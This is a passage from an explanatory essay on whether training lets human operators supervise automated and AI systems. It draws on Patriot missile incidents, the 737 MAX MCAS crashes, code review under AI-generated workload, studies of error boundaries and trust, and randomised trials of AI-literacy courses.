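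The Army then let its units acquire the training equipment but did little about the method of instruction, which Hawley's team considered the most important part. Hawley attributes this partly to old habits. In 2003 the Defense Science Board had predicted that bureaucratic resistance would slow reform. The Army's personnel system also moved soldiers to other jobs before they could become experts. Better courses cannot fix that, because the Army loses much of what it taught each time it reassigns a crew member.

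In 2005 and 2006, a unit prepared to test new Patriot software that was supposed to correct problems from the war. According to Hawley, the unit completed its training events without reaching the performance objectives, and shoot-downs of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them remained all too frequent in the test. Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for.

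By 2017 trainees were practising incidents like those of 2003 and learning how to query the computer's classifications. But Hawley reports that crews still made such mistakes in tests, particularly when they faced something they had never practised. This is consistent with Rasmussen's warning about training for the last accident. The crews may also still have had too little practice of any kind, as Hawley believes, so the results do not prove that good training would fail.

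### MCAS on the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the final report by Indonesia's transport safety investigators, who listed nine contributing factors. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, had a new software function called MCAS. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The sensor on this aircraft was miscalibrated, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

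According to ThePrint, Boeing expected pilots to recognise such a malfunction within one second and react within three more. On a Lion Air flight the day before the crash, the pilots took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, 55 times as long as Boeing had allowed. The crew of Flight 610 never worked out what was wrong.

The assumption affected the design as well as the training. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) says that Boeing did not rate an MCAS malfunction as hazardous or catastrophic, and so did not do the more rigorous analysis that might have exposed the problems. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that MCAS depended on a single sensor and that Boeing's simulator work did not examine repeated activations. Boeing took the three-second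 figure from US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, a general rule about how pilots behave that did not fit what these pilots faced.

The investigators thought it understandable that the pilots responded slowly. AirInsight reports that the pilots were reacting to the growing force on the control column, not to MCAS itself, and at first countered it by pulling on the column. Neither the flight manuals nor the pilots' training gave any guidance on MCAS, which the investigators listed as a contributing factor. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) adds that Boeing had not correctly developed the indicator for the sensor error. As a result, the flight crew could not document the error and tell maintenance staff to look for the bad sensor.

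Instructors cannot teach pilots to handle a function that the manufacturer has not disclosed, and pilots cannot include it in their mental model of the aircraft. General flying knowledge may still help, since the crew that flew the day before the crash stopped MCAS. But it took them nearly four minutes, and the next crew failed. Preparation is therefore at best a slow and unreliable defence against an undisclosed function.

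Disclosure was not enough either. In March 2019, after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, a false sensor reading again set off the function and a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia. Knowing that a function exists prepares pilots much less than practising what to do when it fails close to the ground, with several warnings sounding at once.

Boeing eventually changed both the aircraft and how it prepared pilots. It said in its statement on the Indonesian report that MCAS will turn on only if both sensors agree, will activate only once in response to a false reading, and will never push harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. It also said it was updating the manuals and training. The software changes matter more for safety because they remove the need for a pilot to diagnose MCAS within seconds.

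### Can anyone do this job well?

Some researchers doubt that any realistic preparation can make people good at monitoring a reliable machine. They can point to a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green applies this kind of evidence to law. He examined 41 policies requiring such oversight, and argues that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He thinks these policies also do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable.

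The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because he absorbs the blame for a system over which he had little control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The reprimand that the Army board recommended for the tactical director fits her description well. A finding of "inadequate training" may seem kinder, but it can also keep attention on the crew and away from the people who chose the classification criteria or the automatic mode.

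Hawley's experience with Patriot partly supports the opposite view. Weapon Safe was the kind of design change that critics of human oversight might welcome, and it increased the need for training. Strauch (2017) reaches a similar view in *The Automation-by-Expertise-by-Training Interaction*, using accident reports, regulators' studies and earlier research. He found that transport operators had made identical automation-related errors across a 30-year interval. In his account, automated systems have more capabilities than operators need and interfaces that can make them harder to follow, while training programmes lack the time and resources to produce the necessary expertise. Operators have to gain that expertise on the job, and many never do. Strauch therefore wants designers to match the automation to the expertise that operators will actually have.

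Repeated errors over 30 years, though, could mean either that nobody has prepared operators properly or that people cannot do the job even with good preparation. To find out which, researchers would have to compare well-prepared operators with ordinary ones on the same system. The Patriot demonstration might have become such a comparison if the Army had continued it.

Hawley had become less optimistic by 2017. He wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of such a system. In the same essay, he also says that crews need years of experience with difficult cases, because a system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. These positions are compatible, since expertise may be necessary for good supervision without being sufficient.

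Whether training is sufficient depends on the conditions in which operators work, including how long they have to stay alert. The general who commissioned the Patriot study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An expert may make better use of that minute, but will still have been bored all day. Workload is a different problem. An operator with 50 tracks and one minute has just over a second for each, and has to notice the one that needs attention among the many that don't.

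Authority can also be given to people who can't be consulted in time. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Its controllers could see more of the air traffic, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask for approval. According to Hawley, the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

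Before paying for more training, an organisation can ask whether its best expert, rested and fully informed about the system's faults, would have enough time, information and authority to stop a typical mistake. If not, it has to change the system or the job. In the situation Boeing had imagined for the crew of Flight 610, with four seconds to respond, even an expert would plainly have failed. It is uncertain whether an expert would have succeeded in place of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had a minute and a display that repeated the computer's error.

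### Code reviewers with too little time

Time can also run short in an office, where no single decision is urgent. Software companies normally have a programmer review each proposed change to their code, called a pull request, before adding it to the product. AI tools now write many of these changes, so reviewers have more to read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this at a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

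The company reached its target only in the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

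The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This looks like a shortage of time. The reviewers were programmers who already knew how to examine code, and a course on the weaknesses of AI-written code would not have given them more time to look for those weaknesses. It might help them choose which changes to read closely, but they would still have to approve many others on trust or leave them to the automated reviewer.

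It is less clear that the thinner review did any harm. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that programmers later had to undo, and no sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss unnoticed defects and slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have read it carefully. The study covers one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and He and colleagues regard the productivity gain there as an upper bound.

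For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysed survey responses from 2,590 more. Of those asked, 71 per cent said their reviews had shifted towards larger matters such as design and intent, which may explain some of the missing comments at the other company. But developers who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty in keeping up. The answers are self-reported, and the heaviest users of AI review may also have had the most to review, so the tools could have helped even though the survey didn't show it.

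The developers in that study found it most useful when their organisation gave them time and support for reviewing, when authors checked more of their own AI-written code before submitting it, and when reviewers could concentrate on the most important changes. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and keeping track of the code that nobody reads any more.

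## What it means to understand a system's limits

An operator who has the time and authority to overrule an AI system still has to know when to do it. Employers often tell operators to understand the system's limits, but this can mean several things, and an operator can know some of them without the others. Take an invented case, a radiologist whose tumour-marking software does badly on scans from an older type of machine. She might know any of the following:

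1. That the software errs: it sometimes misses a tumour or marks a harmless shadow.
2. How often it errs: it is wrong on about six scans in every hundred.
3. Under which conditions: its error rate is much higher on scans from the older machine.
4. Why: the developer's examples included few scans from that machine, which produces grainier images.
5. How to recognise such a condition now: the scan on her screen is grainy.
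6. What to do then: she reads the scan herself before looking at the software's marks, or asks a colleague to read it too.

Someone can know the conditions and still not recognise them when they occur. The radiologist may learn about the older machine on a course but fail to notice, late in a long shift, that a scan came from it. The US Army's testers knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but a crew could have used that knowledge only if they also knew what a misclassified aircraft looked like on the display.

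Lee and See end their review of trust in automation with advice that covers part of the list. They recommend teaching operators the automation's expected reliability, the mechanisms that govern its behaviour, its intended use, and how different situations affect what it can do. These cover how often the system errs, why, and under which conditions. Intended use belongs with the conditions because an operator who knows what the designers built a system for can be suspicious when someone uses it for something else. Lee and See also recommend helping people classify the situation they are in, which is the problem of recognition, though this depends as much on the display as on training. They offer less training advice on what the operator should do next.

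Their review also suggests why the conditions are worth teaching. In experiments on automatic controllers, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged people's trust more than a large but constant one. People kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. An operator can work out how to deal with a predictable fault.

### A thousand cases

A worked example shows how much each kind of knowledge is worth. Suppose an operator handles 1,000 cases with an AI aid, 900 of them ordinary and 100 unusual. The aid is right in 98 per cent of the ordinary cases and 60 per cent of the unusual ones, while the operator alone is right in 85 per cent of each. Overriding the aid means ignoring its answer and deciding alone.

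| What the operator does | Right in 900 ordinary cases | Right in 100 unusual cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides every case alone | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| Accepts every answer | 882 | 60 | 942 |
| Overrides a random 10 per cent | 870 | 63 | 933 |
| Overrides exactly the unusual cases | 882 | 85 | 967 |
| Spots 70 per cent of the unusual cases, but also overrides 10 per cent of the ordinary ones | 870 | 78 | 948 |

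An operator who has heard only that the aid "can make mistakes" has a reason to override it but no guidance on when to. If he overrides a tenth of its answers at random, he gets nine fewer cases right than if he had never heard the warning. He may also know that the aid makes 58 mistakes per thousand, that most of the unusual cases come from one source, and why the aid handles them badly, but this knowledge won't improve his results until he can recognize an unusual case when he sees one.

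Even an operator with that skill has to be careful. Each unusual case he takes over adds 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 right answers on average, and each ordinary case he takes over loses 0.98 − 0.85 = 0.13. If he spots a share s of the unusual cases and wrongly flags a share w of the ordinary ones, the total is

942 + 25s − 117w.

False alarms matter a lot because there are nine times as many ordinary cases as unusual ones. An operator who spots 70 per cent of the unusual cases does better than he would by accepting everything only if he wrongly flags fewer than about 15 per cent of the ordinary ones. If he wrongly flags 20 per cent, he gets 936 cases right, which is fewer than if he had accepted everything.

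Knowing the error rate can even mislead people. *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) describes a laboratory study by Wiegmann (2002) in which some participants agreed with an aid about as often as it was supposed to be right, for example 80 per cent of the time. This works only if they disagree when the aid is wrong. On yes-or-no questions, someone who agrees at random on 80 per cent of trials with an aid that is 80 per cent accurate will be right on 68 per cent of all trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80 per cent for someone who always agrees. Because of Wiegmann's result, Woroch and colleagues described the reliability of their own aid in words instead of percentages.

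The thousand-case example assumes that the operator is as good at unusual cases as at ordinary ones. If he too were right in only 60 per cent of the unusual cases, spotting them would help only if he could send them to a specialist. The example also assumes that the aid's answer does not affect his judgement once he decides to override it. That is doubtful, since *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) cites research in which clinicians made more errors than average after seeing incorrect AI predictions. The radiologist who reads the scan before looking at the software's marks avoids this problem.

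The example also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake in an unusual case did five times as much harm as one in an ordinary case, even random overriding would prevent slightly more harm than it caused, because 5 × 25 is more than 117. An air-defence crew might reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid shooting down one airliner, if it had time to deal with them.

Warning operators that a system can be wrong need not make them override it at random. Lee and See describe a study in which pilots used a display that predicted the paths of other aircraft, sometimes wrongly. Pilots who knew the display made mistakes divided their attention better between the predictions and the raw data, which they could check the predictions against. A general warning is most useful when it prompts operators to make a quick check that can expose the mistake, and it can do harm if they instead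 replace the system's answer with a worse guess.

### Trust that depends on the situation

An operator who can recognise the conditions in which a system performs poorly can trust it in some situations and not in others. Hawley and colleagues discuss this idea, situation-specific trust, which they take from work by Raja Parasuraman and others in the late 1990s. On this view, trust should vary with context instead of being all-or-none. The operator normally relies on the automation but is trained to watch for certain situations in which its recommendations are suspect.

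Lee and See distinguish two ways trust can be specific. Trust has functional specificity when it attaches to one function or mode rather than the whole system, as when a Patriot crew trusts the computer to track an object but not to identify it. It has temporal specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability, as when the crew trusts the same display less during radar interference.

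Telling operators when a system is less reliable changes how much they trust it, but the effect on their work is less clear. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, gave air traffic controllers in a simulation a tool that detected conflicts between aircraft. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Controllers who learned this beforehand trusted the tool less in those scenarios, as intended, but performed no better overall than the other controllers. They detected more real conflicts but also reported more false ones. This suggests that the information made them more willing to report conflicts without making them better at telling real ones from false ones.

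The informed controllers also said they accepted the tool's judgements without question more often overall, which was usually right. Knowing where a system is weak may therefore let people question it less where it is strong, which a general warning cannot do.

Woroch and colleagues found that teaching people how a tool arrived at its recommendations, and when these would be good, helped only when people were busy. Sixteen volunteers with no experience of managing air traffic had four minutes to reroute five aircraft around storms. Half of them received this training. In most scenarios a tool recommended one or three routes. When the tool was reliable and gave one recommendation, it picked the best available route for four of the five aircraft. When it was unreliable, its recommendations never included the best route.

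Both groups performed about equally well when they had little other work to do, because they had time to examine the alternatives themselves. When monitoring and reporting tasks kept interrupting them, the group that knew about the tool did better. The result is tentative because each group had only eight people. The volunteers also learned the conditions and the reasons together, so the experiment cannot show which helped.

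In both experiments, the researchers had designed the conditions in which the system performed poorly and could describe them exactly. Operators of real systems seldom get such a clear description, and the conditions may be hard to recognize on a display. Hawley and colleagues support situation-specific trust but doubt that even well-prepared operators could make the decisions it requires, and they call for much more research.

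### Which limits people can learn

Some limits are easier to learn than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* using an error boundary, which separates the inputs a system gets right from those it gets wrong. They write it as a function f(x, h(x)) → {T, F}, where x is the input, h(x) is the system's answer, and the result is true if the answer is correct. The operator's mental model is a second function, m(x′) → {T, F}, which is true when she trusts the system. Here x′ is the set of features she can see, which may differ from those the system uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient does not take his medicine, while the software has only his test results. The operator relies on the system appropriately when m agrees with f.

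An error boundary is parsimonious if a short description captures it. "Wrong for young patients with low blood pressure" is more parsimonious than "wrong for old patients with high blood pressure and for young patients with low blood pressure". A boundary is stochastic if the description does not fully separate mistakes from correct answers, for instance if the system is right for one in ten young patients with low blood pressure. Bansal and colleagues expected parsimonious, non-stochastic boundaries to be easier to learn, especially when each case has few features.

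The researchers tested this with a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI system called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but paid nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin's chance of being right was above 80 per cent. Because the researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, the workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could earn more only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

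On average, the workers' choices came closer to the best possible ones as the game went on, but learning could be slow even when the boundary was simple. In one worker's case, Marvin was wrong whenever the object was a small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its answers on small blue ones. After further losses she learned to override those too, then made another mistake on a small red circle. It took her about 45 rounds to work out that colour had nothing to do with Marvin's errors.

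Bansal and colleagues call her first theory over-fitted because it missed cases that belonged inside the boundary. A worker who distrusted Marvin on every small object would have an over-generalised theory and would give up money on cases Marvin got right. As the researchers had predicted, workers scored higher when the boundary was simpler and less random, and scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose.

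The game was easier to learn from than most jobs are. Workers learned at once whether they had been right, they saw only a few features, and pressing the button always gave the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues also left out the quarter of workers with the lowest scores to remove careless players, which may have removed some careful people who failed to learn the boundary. If people need dozens of rounds to learn about small circles under these conditions, operators who get late or no feedback can't be expected to discover a complicated boundary by themselves.

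The boundary in the thousand-case example is stochastic because the aid is right in 60 per cent of the unusual cases, and this limits how much an operator gains by recognising them. If he knew exactly which 58 of the aid's answers were wrong, and decided only those cases himself with his usual accuracy, he would get about 991 right. If he instead recognised every unusual case and decided all of those himself, he would get 967 right. To close the gap he would need a finer description of the unusual cases, and there may be none that he can see.

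*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) suggests that an AI system that makes more mistakes can be the better choice if its mistakes are easier to predict. In the study, researchers altered the AI in a combat game so that it stopped attacking in specific situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players with better mental models of the AI made better choices about when to use it. Some also used their own soldiers to draw the enemy out of that quarter so that the AI would work properly.

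Those players knew the conditions in which the AI failed precisely enough to change them, so they could do more than accept or override it. Similarly, an inspector whose image classifier fails in poor light could turn on a lamp. For designers who want operators to do this, if the more predictable system is less accurate, whether it is worth choosing depends on how much accuracy they lose.

When developers retrain a system, it may start making mistakes in cases that experienced operators have stopped checking. Operators therefore need to know which cases the new version handles worse, as well as whether it is better overall. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) looks at how developers can keep an update compatible with what users have learned to expect.

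### Language models and human ideas of difficulty

With a human colleague, difficulty is a rough guide to where mistakes will occur. If a junior accountant handles a complicated tax question correctly, her manager will probably not check her addition. This boundary is simple because it depends only on difficulty, and most people know it without training. AI systems' mistakes do not reliably follow this pattern.

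A language model may answer a hard question correctly and fail an easy one, like the question about the surgeon and the boy. Its success may depend less on what makes a question hard for a person, such as the number of steps or the specialist knowledge needed, than on how closely the question resembles text the model learned from. The operator usually cannot see that resemblance, so the boundary between the model's successes and failures seems random to her, or "stochastic" in the terms of Bansal and colleagues. Many AI systems can also give different outputs for slightly different inputs, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* mentions, so one correct answer is weak evidence about the next case.

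Checking only the difficult cases can then be a poor strategy. Suppose an operator in the thousand-case example overrides the aid on the tenth of cases that look hardest to him, and the aid's mistakes are unrelated to how hard a case looks. He is no more likely to catch those mistakes than if he had picked a tenth at random. He will probably get fewer than 933 cases right, because he is also most likely to be wrong himself on the cases he finds hardest.

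For many tasks, difficulty is still some guide to where an AI system will make mistakes, and a mistake on a difficult case may do more harm, so an operator should not ignore difficulty. Researchers have only begun to study how people respond when difficulty is a poor guide. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) addresses this question directly, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

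Until there is better evidence, operators of language models can look for features of a task, other than its difficulty, that may signal a mistake. An office worker can ask whether the agent had access to the document it describes, whether she can check a figure against its source, and whether the request is a slight variation on a very common one. She won't find every mistake this way, but she can answer these questions from what is on her screen.

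### How much of the "why" an operator needs

Bryan Clark and Dan Patt, defence analysts at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, want operators to learn about an AI system roughly as officers learn about their subordinates. Clark and Patt argue in *Treat AI As Intelligence — Not Technology* that operators need to understand the data a system uses, its goals (what its designers set it to maximise or minimise), and how it will pursue them. They say operators do not need to know or write the algorithms, just as an officer does not need to be an expert in biology to lead a squad. They oppose extensive technical training for everyone who works with AI because it is expensive and the skills would quickly fade.

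Joe Chapa, a US Air Force officer and pilot, thinks operators need some knowledge of what goes on behind the screen. He compares them in *Trust and Tech* (2021) to student pilots, who learn how their instruments work so that they can interpret strange readings. An airspeed indicator, for example, depends on a forward-facing pitot tube and on openings called static ports. If ice blocks the tube, the indicator may stop responding to changes in speed but still respond to changes in altitude.

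The airspeed indicator compares the pressure of the oncoming air in the tube with the pressure of the still air outside. When the tube is blocked, the pressure inside it stays at its old value. As the aircraft climbs, the outside pressure falls, so the difference grows and the indicator shows a rising speed. A pilot who doesn't know this may raise the nose to slow down and lose speed that the aircraft needs, while one who does can recognise the pattern and turn to other instruments.

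In this case, knowing a little about why the fault occurs lets the pilot recognise it and respond correctly. It also prepares her for a blockage during a descent, even if the instructor never showed her one.

Chapa also describes an image classifier that researchers trained on part of a collection of 125,000 labelled photographs and then tested on the rest. According to the human labels, men appeared in 30 per cent of the images of people cooking in kitchens, but the classifier labelled only 16 per cent as men. It had exaggerated an imbalance already in the examples.

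An operator who follows the advice of Clark and Patt would know that the training examples contained few men in kitchens, and could guess which way the mistakes would go. But he might expect the classifier to reproduce the imbalance, not enlarge it. The imbalance can grow because a classifier normally gives the most probable label. If the person in a photograph is hard to make out and 70 per cent of the cooks in similar photographs were women, it will label the person "woman" every time, not 70 per cent of the time. An instructor can explain this in a minute, using no mathematics beyond percentages.

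The two positions are fairly close, since how a system pursues its goals is already a kind of mechanism, and Chapa does not want every operator to have a doctorate in engineering. The positions differ mainly on whether an operator who knows the system's data and goals can interpret a surprise. The operator often can if the surprise comes from something missing in the data, but is less likely to if it comes from how the system processes its inputs. For example, the *Vincennes* crew asked about a tracking number that the ship's computer had given to another aircraft. Knowing the system's data and goals would not have revealed this to the crew, though a one-sentence explanation of how it assigned numbers would have.

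The comparison with subordinates also has a weakness. An officer can judge a soldier's strengths and limitations because he has known people all his life, and tired or frightened soldiers behave in much the same way, but he has no such experience with learned systems. If he treats a system as he would a person, he will expect it to make its mistakes on tasks that people find difficult.

Chapa's comparison has two weaknesses. Engineers fully understand a pitot tube, and it fails in a few known ways, but an explanation of a learned system's error may be partly guesswork. Pilots also study the instruments in their own aircraft, while Chapa proposes that the military start by buying general online AI courses. Those courses could explain why classifiers exaggerate imbalances, but not which imbalances a particular targeting system has.

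An explanation may also make people less careful. In a small experiment on writing cover letters, *From Use to Oversight* found that people who had read how their AI writing assistant worked understood it better than those who had read what it did, but left more grammatical errors in their letters.

The best test of whether an operator needs to know a detail of how a system works is whether it would change what she looks for or does. The office worker should know that her agent generates likely-sounding text, because this is why it can describe a customer who does not exist, and so she needs to check names against the records. She does not need to know how training adjusted the model's parameters, since none of her checks depend on it. The engineer who investigates the agent's mistakes may need that knowledge, and so may the specialist who handles the cases the office worker cannot judge.

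## Whether courses about AI improve its use

The argument for educating operators assumes that general knowledge about AI carries over to the task. An office worker might pass a test on how language models come to make false statements, then accept a summary that contains one. A quiz can measure her knowledge, but measuring how well she uses the system requires giving her a mixture of right and wrong outputs and counting how many of the wrong ones she rejects and how many of the right ones she keeps.

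Many employers now run courses in AI literacy, the EU AI Act's term for the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way. Few researchers have tested whether people who take such courses catch more errors. In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists studied the similar question of whether lessons in theory helped people find faults in machinery.

### Theory and fault-finding in process plants

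In *Diagnosis of plant failure from a control panel* (1977), Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan taught people to name a fault in a chemical plant from the readings on its control panel. One group learned nothing about how the plant worked, another learned a simple theory of it, and another learned rules for diagnosis. One rule was that a high level in a vessel and a low outflow point to a failed pump or a closed valve.

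The groups did about equally well on faults they had practised. On new faults, the people who had learned the rules did best, and those who had learned the theory did no better than those who had learned neither. Someone who understands vessels and pumps could work out the rule about levels and flows, but would have to do it while looking at a panel full of readings. The people who had learned the rules already knew where to look and what a combination of readings meant.

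Morris and Rouse reached a similar conclusion in their 1985 review of research on troubleshooting. They found that teaching theoretical principles alone is not an effective way to produce good troubleshooters, who also need to learn how to use what they know. Jonassen and Hung argue in *Learning to Troubleshoot* (2006) that traditional courses emphasised either theory or specific procedures, and that neither gave learners a transferable skill. Shepherd and colleagues' rules were broader than a procedure for one fault, which may be why they helped with new faults.

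Theory sometimes helps. In a later experiment with a simulated plant, people who had learned a technical account of the plant did better than people who had learned diagnostic rules of thumb, but only on new faults from familiar categories. Neither group could solve faults from an unfamiliar category. This is discouraging for operators of AI systems, because the errors that nobody has listed may also be of an unfamiliar kind.

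Nuclear engineers in the Nordic countries also became interested in diagnostic rules. *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants* (Goodstein, 1986) reports that highly skilled troubleshooters in several industries used effective search strategies that did not come from formal theory. A course in diagnostic rules gave operators a method for handling disturbances with few or no instructions. They were very satisfied with the course for this reason, but this doesn't show that they diagnosed faults any better.

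### When it helps to know how a device works

Some kinds of theory are more useful to an operator than others. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, proposed that knowing how a device works helps people only if they can infer from that knowledge what to do. By that standard, the relevance of the knowledge matters more than its depth. They pointed out that almost everyone can use the telephone system, though hardly anyone knows how it works.

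The researchers tested the idea on 40 people with a control panel of switches, buttons and lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash, and participants had to learn ten procedures, eight of them for malfunctions. Half first studied a diagram of the device, which the researchers presented as the control panel for a weapon on the starship *Enterprise*. The diagram showed how power flowed from the ship through a booster to two accumulators and on to the weapon, and which control opened each path. These participants had to pass a quiz on the diagram before they went on. The others learned the procedures by rote.

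The people who had studied the diagram learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the others, and got 80 per cent of the later tests right, compared with 67. A week later, they skipped unnecessary steps in the procedures 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the others. Learning the diagram took about 19 minutes and saved only about 13 minutes on the procedures, so the lesson was worthwhile for what people remembered and could adapt, but it did not save time overall.

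Knowing the diagram did not ensure that people used it. In one malfunction, a light showed that the main accumulator was working, so the fault had to be in the weapon and trying the other accumulator could not help. Of the people who had learned the diagram, 80 per cent tried it anyway, as did 90 per cent of those who had not. They seem to have picked up the habit of always trying the other accumulator. The people who had learned the diagram were also more likely to give up without pressing the firing button, because they wrongly concluded that the device could not work.

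In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) tested which part of the lesson had helped. Thirty people received different amounts of instruction, then had to work out for themselves how to operate the weapon in ten situations. One group read an invented account of the weapon's physics, involving antimatter and "energon rings", and passed a quiz on it, but learned nothing about the controls.

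| What people had learned about the device | Average number of actions they tried |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how it works | 24.3 |
| General principles of the weapon | 17.7 |
| How the controls connect to the parts, without the *Star Trek* story | 6.3 |
| How the controls connect to the parts, with the story | 6.3 |

The difference between 24.3 and 17.7 could easily be chance, since the two groups had only five people each. Learning the connections had a much larger effect, with or without the story. Kieras concluded that people benefit from knowing which control affects which part, because it lets them infer each step.

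A general lecture on neural networks may be true and even interesting, but an office worker learns little from it about what to do with the summary on her screen. More useful training would explain which folders her agent can open, whether it reads long documents in full, and what happens to its notes when she starts a new session. For example, if she knows that the agent reads only the first part of a long contract, she can infer that she has to check the last clauses herself.

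However, the control panel behaved exactly as its diagram implied. No diagram of an AI agent can show where its language model will make a mistake, because the mistake arises within that single part. The kind of theory that helped most in these experiments therefore covers only part of what an AI operator has to supervise.

### Lessons assigned at random

To measure a course's effect, researchers have to compare people who took it with similar people who did not. The most reliable way is to assign the course at random, so that the groups differ on average only in what they were taught. Two experiments with AI assigned courses this way.

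Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin studied short lessons on machine learning in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2022). Members of the public made decisions with the help of a model. Some first received a tutorial on either machine learning in general or the particular model they would use, and some of the tutorials were interactive. Some of the cases involved distribution shift.

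The tutorials helped only people who were good at the task themselves, and only if the tutorial was interactive and dealt with the model they were using. These people relied less on the model where they could do better than it. People who were poor at the task relied on the model to the same extent whichever tutorial they had, or if they had none. This makes sense because rejecting a wrong answer is useful only to someone who can find a better one. The result also agrees with Kieras's, since the lesson that helped was about the system people were going to use.

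In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested a different kind of lesson, an overview of how to write good instructions for the language model GPT-4, on 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4 without the overview, and some used it after the overview. The researchers designed one task that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, and finding the right answer required combining a spreadsheet with details in interview notes.

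About 84 per cent of the consultants got the answer right without AI, compared with about 70 per cent of those who had GPT-4 alone and only about 60 per cent of those who had GPT-4 and the overview. On separate tasks that suited the model, such as thinking up new products, the consultants who had the overview did slightly better than those who had only the tool. The overview therefore seems to have made them better at getting good work from GPT-4 but worse at noticing its mistakes. Overconfidence is a plausible explanation, since people who have just had a lesson on a tool may feel that they can judge its answers.

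The overview was brief and focused more on using the tool than on checking it, so the experiment does not show that all courses do harm. But many workplace courses teach mainly how to write instructions for a language model, and the experiment gives a reason to doubt that this also prepares people to catch the model's errors.

Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may not be easier to catch. In a review, Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

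### Trained doctors and faulty advice

Doctors have more at stake than paid volunteers, and they have years of education in the subject the AI advises them on. In a randomised trial published in NEJM AI in 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations.

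Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors, and the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent. If the entire 11.6-point difference came from the three faulty cases, the scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

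The trial shows that physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice even after twenty hours of training, which is far longer than the tutorials in the other experiments. It cannot show whether the course helped, because the researchers assigned the faulty advice at random but not the training. The trained physicians lost 23 points on the faulty cases. The course would have halved the loss if untrained physicians had lost 46 points, but would have had no effect if they had also lost 23.

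The physicians in the comparison group had access to sound advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from faulty advice with the lost benefit of sound advice. A trial that separated these effects and also measured the effect of the course would need six groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving sound advice, faulty advice or no advice.

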